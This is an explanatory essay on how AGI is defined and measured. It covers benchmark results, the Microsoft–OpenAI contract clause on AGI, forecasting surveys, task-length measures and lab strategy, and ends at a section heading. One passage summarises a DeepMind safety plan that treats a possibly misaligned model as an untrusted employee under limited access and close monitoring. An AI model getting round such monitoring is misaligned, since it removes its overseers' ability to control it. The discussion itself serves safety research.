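Huxiu reports that the length of task Astra can handle falls from about 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. For an employer who needs reliable work, Astra is therefore much less independent than the 12-hour figure suggests. Huxiu also describes a small AI-managed shop in San Francisco that lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without much thought. One shop proves little, since plenty of human shopkeepers lose money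 too, but the result is far from passing Suleyman's test of turning $100,000 into $1 million.

Two months before Astra's release, Epoch AI launched a benchmark based on a complicated board game to test whether models improve through repeated attempts at a hard task. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) concluded that they struggle to. This seems to conflict with the results on ARC-AGI-3. Perhaps Astra is better than the models Epoch tested, or perhaps models find it easier to work out the rules of a simple game than to keep improving at a complicated one.

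### Which definitions do these models meet?

Agüera y Arcas defines AGI by breadth, which is the easiest definition to satisfy. Astra meets it, as the models of 2023 did.

Suleyman's 2026 definition, "as good as most people at most things", is probably met too, if "things" means mental work at a computer. Most adults can't write software, draft a contract or lay out a circuit board, and Astra can do all three to some standard. If "things" also includes cooking dinner and looking after a toddler, Astra falls far short of the definition.

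Legg's "minimal AGI" requires the mental abilities that people typically have. This may be harder for Astra than the expert tasks, because some of its weakest abilities are ones that nearly everyone has. Most people, for example, get better at a board game after playing it twenty times. Walsh's eight-year-old is a challenge to this definition in particular, and nobody has tested Astra widely enough on ordinary abilities to settle whether it meets the definition.

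"Competent AGI", on Google DeepMind's scale, requires performance at least equal to that of the median skilled adult. Forrester's title suggests that AGI has arrived at roughly this level. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who studies AI at work, uses a slightly higher standard. He requires AGI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. He says its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer about simple errors or made-up facts. Almost meeting his standard could well be enough for Competent AGI, but deciding properly would take a large set of tasks with scores from skilled adults, which the results above mostly lack.

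The best models do not meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Much of that work is physical. Even at desk work, the models fall short of Epoch's staff on every task, and their reliable working time is closer to an hour than a day. Brockman may have been thinking of OpenAI's other definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". That definition is easier to claim to have met because, as Johnson's questions pointed out, it does not specify which humans or what the systems must be smarter at.

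Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, gives a mixed result. Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's games with fewer actions than most successful players, which counts in its favour. But the definition also accounts for a system's prior experience, and Astra began with far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A person also usually keeps a skill after learning it, whereas Astra may not.

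GPT-5 also earned nothing for storing long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' score out of 100. OpenAI has since given Astra a way to keep notes and search its earlier work when it uses the company's coding tool. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably say that this works around the weakness without fixing it. But Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in its own network or on a scratchpad is a detail, and that what matters is whether it can learn and adapt to its user. He has a good point about facts, since a person who looks up an address in a diary has the address. His argument is less convincing for skills, since someone who reads careful notes on a piano lesson will not play as well as someone who has practised. Until notes work for skills too, a system can do well on this test but still fall short of 100.

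Amodei's "powerful AI" has to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. This now looks plausible in mathematics, at least for OpenAI's internal model. The AI research experiment is evidence against it in that field, and the models' trouble choosing what matters would be a handicap in nearly every field.

Suleyman's 2023 bar is the one that AI most clearly fails to meet. Under it, a machine is not AGI if even one person still beats it at a single skill, whatever it achieves in mathematics. Epoch found several such skills by looking only at its own staff, rather than at the best analysts in the world.

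### Why arrival is hard to agree on

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, has compared AGI to the destination of a long drive. A vague destination gives a clear direction while it is far away, but as people get close they start to disagree about whether they have arrived.

Suppose a family is driving from London to Edinburgh. For the first several hours, it doesn't matter whether "Edinburgh" means the city boundary, the castle or a cousin's flat, because all three are to the north. When the car passes the first suburban houses, one child says they have arrived and another says they haven't, even though both can see where the car is, because they mean different things by "Edinburgh".

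When OpenAI started in 2015, AGI was a useful direction because AI systems were so narrow that almost any definition called for more general and more capable ones. By 2026, different definitions called for different work. A developer who wants AI to outperform people at paid work needs to make it more reliable, while one who uses Chollet's definition needs to make it better at learning.

The comparison also counters an argument in Huxiu that the disagreement itself proves AGI hasn't arrived, since a real arrival would end it. If Irving is right, disputes should get worse as AGI gets closer. But they don't prove that anyone has reached it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig started a very similar argument in 2023, when the models were far weaker.

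The comparison is too simple in one respect, because a car is in only one place at a time, while AI has advanced further in some kinds of work than in others. The best systems are well past any reasonable idea of human level in mathematics, but they are still behind the staff of one research group in judging which results matter. Asking how far AI has got in each kind of work is more informative than asking whether AGI has been reached. But anyone who has promised to do something when AGI is reached still has to answer the vaguer question, and by 2026 companies had written AGI into contracts and forecasters had predicted dates for it.

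## What happened when contracts and forecasts relied on the word?

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and gained the right to commercialise only its pre-AGI technology. For nearly seven years, a large amount of money depended on a term that neither company could define precisely. People forecasting AGI's arrival had a similar problem, because small changes in a question's wording could shift the predicted date by decades.

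### What AGI would have triggered

In its announcement of the deal, OpenAI explained that it needed capital for computing power and would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to get it (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI. An AGI system would then fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms, according to an OpenAI web page quoted by Fortune (2024). Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones.

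The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) gives the contract's definition of AGI, which is almost the same as the one in OpenAI's Charter. The main difference is that the contract refers to a single "highly autonomous system", which strictly excludes a collection of specialised programs. The contract is no more specific than the Charter about which work counts.

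The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that the clause was probably an easy concession for Microsoft in 2019. Court documents reviewed by GeekWire, a technology news site, support this. OpenAI had just capped its investors' profits, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that month that the cap was too high to be "terribly constraining". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from renting computing power to OpenAI, so the company had little reason to fight over a machine that might never exist.

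### The $100 billion threshold

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a further agreement in 2023. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that, under this agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

The $100 billion figure was for total profit, not revenue or annual profit, though some accounts blur these distinctions. When the figure became public, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. The wording Willison quotes requires only the "ability" to generate the profits, so OpenAI might not have had to earn them first.

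The number makes more sense as protection for investors than as a measure of intelligence. It matched the most the early investors could receive under the profit cap, so OpenAI could not use this definition to cut them off until it had systems that could earn enough to pay them in full. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a similar sum, $92 billion, as the target return on an investment of about $13 billion.

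Profit is a poor guide to what a machine can do. A fairly ordinary chatbot could eventually make $100 billion if it was cheap to run and enough people paid for it. A system that outperformed every living scientist might never make that much if rivals had equally good systems and competition pushed prices down to cost.

Reports also differ on how the profit test fitted with the original definition. The Decoder describes it as an added requirement, so a system would have to outperform people at most valuable work and also be able to make the required profit. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, describes two separate triggers, a declaration by the board or the profit threshold. If both conditions had to hold, the board could not have declared AGI for many years. Microsoft's reported fear of a premature declaration makes more sense if the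 board could act without waiting for the profits.

### How the clause became leverage

By 2025 the clause gave OpenAI bargaining power because its board could declare AGI by itself. According to Fortune (2025), people saw this as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own, according to Ticong. Microsoft therefore depended on OpenAI for the technology and on OpenAI's board to decide when its access would stop.

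In the middle of that year, the companies were renegotiating and OpenAI executives believed they were close to declaring AGI, according to Slashdot's summary of an Ars Technica article. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already dismissed self-proclaimed AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In August, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder, while OpenAI was still negotiating over a contract that relied on it.

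OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay within limits on computing power, but these were well above what the leading models of the time required. Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November 2025.

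| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Pre-AGI technology only | Until 2032, including AGI | Until 2032, including AGI |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Pre-AGI technology only | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Pre-AGI technology only | Until the panel verifies AGI or 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
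| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Pre-AGI technology only | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Not with OpenAI's research | Allowed, with computing limits if it uses OpenAI's technology | Not mentioned |

The panel reduced the risk of a premature declaration, but it did not clarify the threshold. OpenAI announced the panel without naming its members or giving criteria for them to apply. OpenAI also kept control of the timing, because the panel would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI.

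A lot of money was still at stake. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI had sales of $30 billion a year, bringing verified AGI forward by a year would save it about $6 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount. Each company therefore had a reason to interpret the definition in its own favour, even without being dishonest. Two fair-minded people can disagree about whether a system outperforms humans at "most" work, and each is likely to find the profitable answer more convincing.

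On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own deal stood. They confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but they did not publish the definition in the statement (OpenAI, 2026).

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the deal. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge concluded the same. They are almost certainly right about the payments and the exclusive rights, which AGI can no longer end. The announcement does not mention confidential research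 methods, so AGI might still affect Microsoft's access to those.

Over the life of the deal, the companies tried most of the usual remedies for a vague contract term. They first added a financial threshold, which was easier to check but did not measure ability. Then they appointed a neutral judge, who would have had to apply the same unclear definition. Finally, they used a date, 2030, which requires no judgement about AI. A vague threshold had been tolerable in 2019, when AGI seemed distant and nobody expected to use the clause soon. As AGI seemed to get closer, the party with the power to declare it gained leverage, and the other party had good reason to make concessions in return for certainty.

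Musk's lawsuit also involved AGI, because he accused OpenAI of violating its charitable mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. But the judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks, The Information reported on the day of closing arguments. The jury could consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises without deciding what AGI was. That question couldn't be avoided under the Microsoft contract, because the parties' rights depended on whether AGI had arrived.

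The end of the clause also affects how to interpret later claims about AGI. When Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, the phrase no longer put Microsoft's exclusive rights or revenue share at risk. A year earlier, OpenAI's lawyers would probably have wanted to review it before he used it publicly.

### Two questions that should have had the same answer

In surveys of AI researchers, nobody stood to gain from the answer, but the definition still had a large effect. In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and they reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

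Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A different group of 774 estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, which applied the same standard to every occupation rather than every task. Both groups were to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, in which being human is itself an advantage.

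Grace and her colleagues also varied how they asked for the dates. They asked some people how likely the milestone was within a fixed number of years, such as 20, and others how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability, such as 50%. They then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the average curve reached 50%.

| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Gap |
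|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The researchers expected machines to do every task better than people decades before they could do every occupation, although the two questions sound almost the same. Logically, the occupations should come first, if anything. An accountant's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people can also do everything an accountant does. But machines might be able to do every job before they can do a few unpaid tasks that belong to no occupation.

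One possible reason for the gap is that people answering the question about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious about the whole economy. People may also feel that a job is more than its tasks, since someone has to notice what needs doing and take responsibility when it goes wrong. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found the same gap among the 352 researchers who answered in 2016, so it is not limited to one survey.

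A separate survey from 2019 makes these dates look even less reliable. The survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked researchers when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker paid to do them. That is much easier than doing every task better than any worker, yet the date for a 50% chance was 2060, almost the same as in 2016. By contrast, replacing "task" with "occupation" moved the date by about 70 years or more. The researchers seem to have been reacting more to a general impression of very advanced AI than to the exact definition.

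The forecast date for full automation also moved 48 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the two, which may explain the change, but a forecast that can move by half a century in one year is not much use for planning. A government that relied on the 2047 date would have very different pension and education policies from one that relied on 2116.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

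Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters, tried to avoid this problem by writing out exactly what would count. It has two main questions about AGI. For "weakly general" AI, a single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition
- score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
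- do better than three-quarters of test-takers on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam
- explore all 24 rooms of the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s, after less than 100 hours of play

The question about full "general AI" has harder criteria. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine and can send it pictures and sound. It also has to answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve job-interview programming problems, and, when connected to a suitable robot, assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

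With criteria like these, forecasters who disagree are still predicting the same event. In 2020 the typical forecast for the harder question was roughly 50 years away, and by early 2025 it had moved to the early 2030s. Because the criteria stayed fixed, this shift shows a change of opinion more clearly than the surveys of researchers can.

But precise criteria go out of date. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019. The exams and programming problems were difficult when Metaculus chose them, but they are probably the easiest parts for today's best models. Metaculus's harder question now depends largely on the model car task and on whether anyone organises the Turing test. A question can also stay open because nobody checks whether a model meets the criteria. For example, AI companies have little commercial reason to find out how quickly their main model learns *Montezuma's Revenge*.

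The list also determines which kind of AGI people are predicting. A system that proves famous theorems but can't control a robot doesn't meet the harder question's criteria, although it might satisfy a definition limited to cognitive work. Metaculus made its questions answerable by choosing one interpretation of AGI, but a newspaper that reports the result as "forecasters expect AGI by 2032" doesn't tell readers which one.

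### How recent forecasts turned out

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He concluded that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

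| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
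| The largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | AI researchers, December 2024 | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd blames part of his error on how he read benchmark scores. A score that doubles at regular intervals goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, but someone who sees only the first step may expect the next score to be 6%. He also often assumed progress would be halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, but the faster trend continued.

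Todd's review has limits. He made several of the forecasts himself, and many of the outcomes share a cause, since better models improve both test scores and revenue. Eighteen months of fast progress also don't prove that the next 18 will be fast. Not every forecast underestimated the pace of change. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, and he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

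Test scores rose much faster than expected, while the wider economy changed about as little as expected. Someone who defines AGI by cognitive ability should therefore have moved their predicted date much earlier, but someone who defines it by economic effects had much less reason to.

In March 2025 Todd published an article asking whether AGI would arrive by 2030. When he went back to it, he checked its specific predictions. He could only score those that had a number and a date, and he could not look up whether AGI had come any closer.

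### Measuring the length of tasks

Many forecasters now prefer narrower milestones, and one of the most popular is the length of task that an AI can finish. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. The models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results. It can be written like this:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

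Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Huxiu's figures for Astra, about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%, imply a b of about 0.6. On the same curve, an employer who needed 90% reliability could give Astra only tasks of up to about 18 minutes. At 99%, the limit would be about 19 seconds, but that figure extrapolates the curve too far to be trusted.

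The measure also lets forecasters show their reasoning. Todd reports that most of them expected AI to reach three hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. To get from three hours to a working month of about 167 hours, the length would have to double 5.8 times. That would take until the autumn of 2029 if it doubles every seven months, as METR found for the years from 2019 to early 2025, or until the spring of 2028 if it doubles every four months. People who disagree about the date can see that they disagree about the rate of doubling, which a year of new results will help to settle.

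Task length has its own problems as a measure. Todd's figure of three hours in April is hard to reconcile with Huxiu's 70 minutes for Astra, a newer model, unless the figures come from different tasks or test conditions. Software tasks also tend to have clear right answers, so the results may not carry over to managing staff or running a shop. The tests get more expensive as models improve, because someone has to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each task.

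A narrower milestone than AGI has the same problem if nobody defines it beforehand. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have said they want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, they plan to "define what that means" when the time comes, instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. OpenAI would then judge its own success, much as its board could under the original contract with Microsoft.

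AGI is a poor measure of progress because it has no unit. Researchers can measure a doubling in task length or a ten-point rise in a test score, but "closer to AGI" means little until someone chooses a definition, and each definition gives a different distance. AGI is even worse as a threshold when money depends on reaching it, as Microsoft and OpenAI found. It works better as a direction, at least while it is still far off, as in Irving's comparison with a long drive.

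## What is the case for organising a lab around AGI?

Microsoft and OpenAI found AGI too vague to rely on in a contract, but the people who run AGI labs still defend it as a goal. Their arguments are easy to overrate because people often confuse three separate claims: that AGI is possible, that general methods work, and that a lab should make AGI its goal.

Demis Hassabis's favourite argument, that the human brain proves general intelligence can exist, supports the claim that AGI is possible, but not that labs should aim for it. A biologist could likewise believe that human cloning is possible and still think no laboratory should attempt it. Some researchers accept that machines will surpass people but reject AGI as the aim. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, expect AI to learn to exceed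 humans at anything important that humans do, yet call generality the wrong "North Star".

### Do general systems beat specialised ones?

Programming contests offer an unusually clear comparison between specialised and general AI systems, because OpenAI has tried one of each on the same problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a competition for secondary-school students. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes both attempts.

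The specialised system, o1-ioi, was a reasoning model with extra training in programming. It wrote 10,000 programs for each part of each problem. Software ran these on test inputs, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, and ranked the groups by a scoring rule that the researchers had tuned on earlier contests. The system then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit human contestants had, and finished near the middle of the field.

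OpenAI later gave the problems to o3, a newer model, without any of this machinery. o3 made about 1,000 attempts at each problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 on which it had done the most computing, which was enough for a gold medal. During training, o3 had developed its own way of checking its work, writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of its faster solution.

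OpenAI used far more computing power to train o3, so generality doesn't explain the whole difference. Supporters of general systems would reply that this is a good reason to spend the money on them. The ranking rule for o1-ioi helped only in contests, while o3 was also much better than its predecessor at fixing bugs in real software.

| System | Problems | Specially adapted to the contest? | Score | Gold-medal threshold |
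|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | IOI 2024 | Yes | 213 | about 360 |
| o3 | IOI 2024 | No | 396 | about 360 |
| Ultra-CC | IOI 2026 | Yes | 535 | 361 |
| Ultra-CC's general version | IOI 2026 | No | 522 (average of five runs) | 361 |

The 2026 results come from *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026). Ultra-CC, the version adapted to the contest, competed live and beat the best human contestant by 37 points. The general version also beat the best human on average, although its worst run fell about three points short. Adapting the system to the contest added only about 14 points. But the general version also came out of research on coding contests, so these results show only that a final round of specialisation added little, and specialisation in general may still be useful.

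AlphaFold is the best example on the other side, because it succeeded without being able to do unrelated tasks such as drafting an email. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and an average protein has roughly 10^300 possible shapes. Biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures over several decades. AlphaFold learned from these and predicted structures for all 200 million known proteins within about a year. In a Stanford talk published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis said that three million researchers in 190 countries use it.

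In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis says he looks for three things in a problem for today's AI: too many possible answers to try one by one, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn which answers are plausible, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding met all three conditions, and a lab that finds another such problem may not need AGI to solve it. Deciding which scientific question to ask has no clear measure of success, and Hassabis considers it the hardest part of science.

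Goldfeder and colleagues make a more theoretical objection, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. Since energy and computing power are limited, they argue, a system that concentrates them on a few tasks will outperform one that spreads them across many. Hassabis accepts the theorem, but it has the same weakness as LeCun's calculation about the brain, because nobody cares about most of the problems it covers. The problems people do care about have a lot in common, so a system can often use what it learns from one to solve another.

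AlphaFold is partly a product of research into general methods. DeepMind took on Go because it hoped the methods it developed there would carry over to other subjects. AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and searched only among those, and AlphaFold narrowed down protein shapes in a similar way. DeepMind started AlphaFold as soon as the team returned from AlphaGo's 2016 match in Seoul. This suggests that a lab looking for general methods can produce better specialised tools than one working through a list of applications. It is a good argument for general research, but a weaker one for insisting on a single system that does everything.

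### A reason to keep going

DeepMind's business plan in 2010 was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis recalls that this confused investors. One of the company's first experiments was with *Pong*, a 1970s video game in which two bats hit a ball back and forth. The system's only input was the screen's 20,000 pixels, and for months it didn't win a point. DeepMind had only a couple of million dollars, which was running out, and a company with an ordinary product plan would have had little reason to spend the last of its money on *Pong*. Hassabis wondered whether he was 20 years too early. Then the system won a point, and soon it was winning whole games.

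OpenAI also uses the goal to decide what to give up. Brockman told Stratechery that computing power is so scarce, and the field so crowded, that the company has to "prune" its projects. It cancelled Sora, its video generator, which he called amazing technology but too focused on entertainment to be a priority. He also wants OpenAI to build "one AGI, one system, one unified stack" for both consumers and businesses, which could book a customer's haircut as well as help them at work. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Stratechery asked Altman for one idea that explained a month of product announcements and infrastructure deals. He replied that OpenAI was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence".

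Many of these decisions may not depend on AGI. A company that is short of computing power has to cancel something, whatever its mission. Nor does the goal clearly favour cancelling Sora, since a lab could also cite AGI as a reason to build a video generator. Hassabis is impressed that Google's video model has picked up some intuitive physics, such as how liquids flow, just from watching videos. The goal also didn't keep OpenAI ahead in every important area. Brockman conceded "some truth" in the criticism that the company was late to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of just answering questions.

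A goal that unites people can also serve mainly to raise money. The journalist Brian Merchant, in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes AGI as a "lodestar" for generative AI companies and considers it essential to understanding their business models. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted in April 2025 that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI, arguing that the fixation distracts from building useful technology, according to Fortune (2025).

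The *Pong* story is still good evidence that a distant goal can keep researchers going through a long period of failure. But it comes from a company that succeeded, and the founders of failed AI companies probably believed in their goals just as strongly. A lab also needs a much more specific plan to choose between two promising projects.

### Preparing for what the lab intends to build

Google DeepMind's safety research shows how a stated goal can shape a lab's plans. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that for most risks a developer can release a product in stages, watch for problems and fix them. This doesn't work for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, so developers have to prepare for those before they have much evidence, and they may prepare for the wrong thing.

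Shah and colleagues therefore describe the system they have in mind. It is an "Exceptional AGI", level 4 on Google DeepMind's scale and one below "Superhuman". They thought in April 2025 that developers could plausibly build such powerful systems by 2030. Several parts of their plan follow from this description:

- **Supervision.** People may be unable to judge the system's work, just as most people can't tell whether one of AlphaGo's moves is good. One proposal is to have two copies of the model point out flaws in each other's answers while a person acts as judge.
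- **Timing.** The system may arrive soon, so they prefer safeguards that engineers can add to current training methods. Other approaches might offer stronger guarantees but not be ready in time.
- **Containment.** Training may fail to give the model the aims its developers intended. They would therefore also treat it like an employee they don't trust, with limited access and close monitoring.

A lab doesn't have to want AGI to do this work, and a government that hoped nobody would ever build an Exceptional AGI could fund it. Shah and colleagues admit that they can't pinpoint the level of ability at which each danger would appear, and they use level 4 mainly as an illustration. Their plan depends on describing the system's abilities, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. But a lab building such a system can test the safeguards on its own models and change how it trains them, which outsiders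 usually can't.

The plan also has large gaps, and Shah and colleagues call it "a roadmap rather than a solution". They leave the new risks of superintelligence for later. They also leave out governance, though they consider it at least as important as the technical work. Nor do they cover harms that no single developer causes, such as those from competition between companies. A goal shared by rival labs could make that competition worse.

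Even a successful safety programme might create a different danger. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that an aligned AGI, meaning one that pursues the goals people give it, could be very useful to people who want to cause a catastrophe. It argues that many current alignment methods plausibly increase this risk, although in principle some methods need not. Shah and colleagues plan for misuse by restricting who can use dangerous abilities and making models harder to steal, but they note that this works only if every leading developer takes similar precautions, since attackers can use the model of any developer that doesn't.

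OpenAI has also planned for how to share the benefits of AGI. In April 2026 Altman listed five principles to guide the company's work on AGI: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Because he expects AGI, he raises questions that an ordinary software company could ignore, such as whether governments will need new economic models so that everyone shares in the wealth. He wants democratic processes, and not just AI labs, to settle key decisions about AI. He also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

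Altman does not say what would start such a period or who would decide that it could end. He also reserves the right to change the principles, though he promises to explain when and why. For example, he can imagine giving users less freedom in order to make society more resilient. This flexibility is sensible when nobody knows what AGI will be like, but it makes the principles hard to enforce.

### How much could people gain?

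Hassabis expects AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to arrive at that impact ten times faster. He most wants to see better health, especially in poorer countries, followed by progress on energy and the environment. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that he also runs, hopes to cut the time needed to find a drug from years to months. He argues that if the cost also fell from billions of dollars to tens of millions, the company could afford to find cures for diseases that mostly affect people who can't pay for treatment.

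Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America. Electricity first provided light in the evening and later made possible many advances in medicine and sanitation. They say average lifespans had risen by about 23 years by the end of the twentieth century, partly because of electrification.

AI can bring big benefits without AGI, as AlphaFold shows. At Stanford, Hassabis said he would have preferred scientists to build AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where they could criticise each other's ideas and understand each step before taking the next. He said this might have delayed AGI by ten years, but in the meantime researchers would have used parts of the technology to build specialised systems for curing diseases. He also thinks the industry should stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and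 do it, and that there should be "20 AlphaFolds" by now.

If Hassabis is right, the potential benefits justify developing AGI eventually, but not at the current pace. Waiting ten years would still delay any cures that need a general system, and nobody knows how many do. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, which shows that general systems can do important scientific work. But mathematicians had posed that problem long before, and Hassabis's test for AGI includes coming up with deep new questions.

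Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave another reason for OpenAI to build the technology itself in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), arguing that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult. They wrote that the benefits are so large, and the cost of building it is falling so quickly, that preventing it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail, so "we have to get it right".

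The AI Now Institute objects that talk of AGI gives the technology "a veneer of inevitability". If people believe that another company will build it anyway, governments have an excuse to do nothing. OpenAI's argument is partly open to this criticism, because one reason it gave for superintelligence being hard to stop was the growing number of organisations building it, and OpenAI was one of them. Still, if one lab gave up alone, the others would probably continue. That supports agreements between labs and governments more than it supports any one company's project, and in the same post OpenAI did call for an international authority to inspect the most powerful systems.

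### Would it help to drop the word?

Supporters of the term "AGI" can argue that dropping it would only hide what the labs are trying to do. If OpenAI deleted the term from its mission, its staff would probably go on training the same models. Anthropic avoids the term but still expects to build something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. When a company openly says that it wants to build a machine that outperforms people, the public can object and politicians can regulate it.

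This argument works only if people can tell roughly what a lab means by AGI. Hassabis has warned against using AGI as a marketing term, and heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him insisting that it must have all human cognitive abilities: "And I mean all." So when he says that his company is aiming for AGI, people have a fair idea of what he means. OpenAI's use of the term is now much harder to interpret, and outsiders can't check the company's progress towards a goal it describes so vaguely. At the launch of Astra, reporters asked Brockman whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler.

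Honesty requires a lab to be open about its aim, but the lab can do that without the word "AGI". Saying which kinds of work it wants machines to do, and by when, tells people more than the word alone.

### How the labs have qualified the goal

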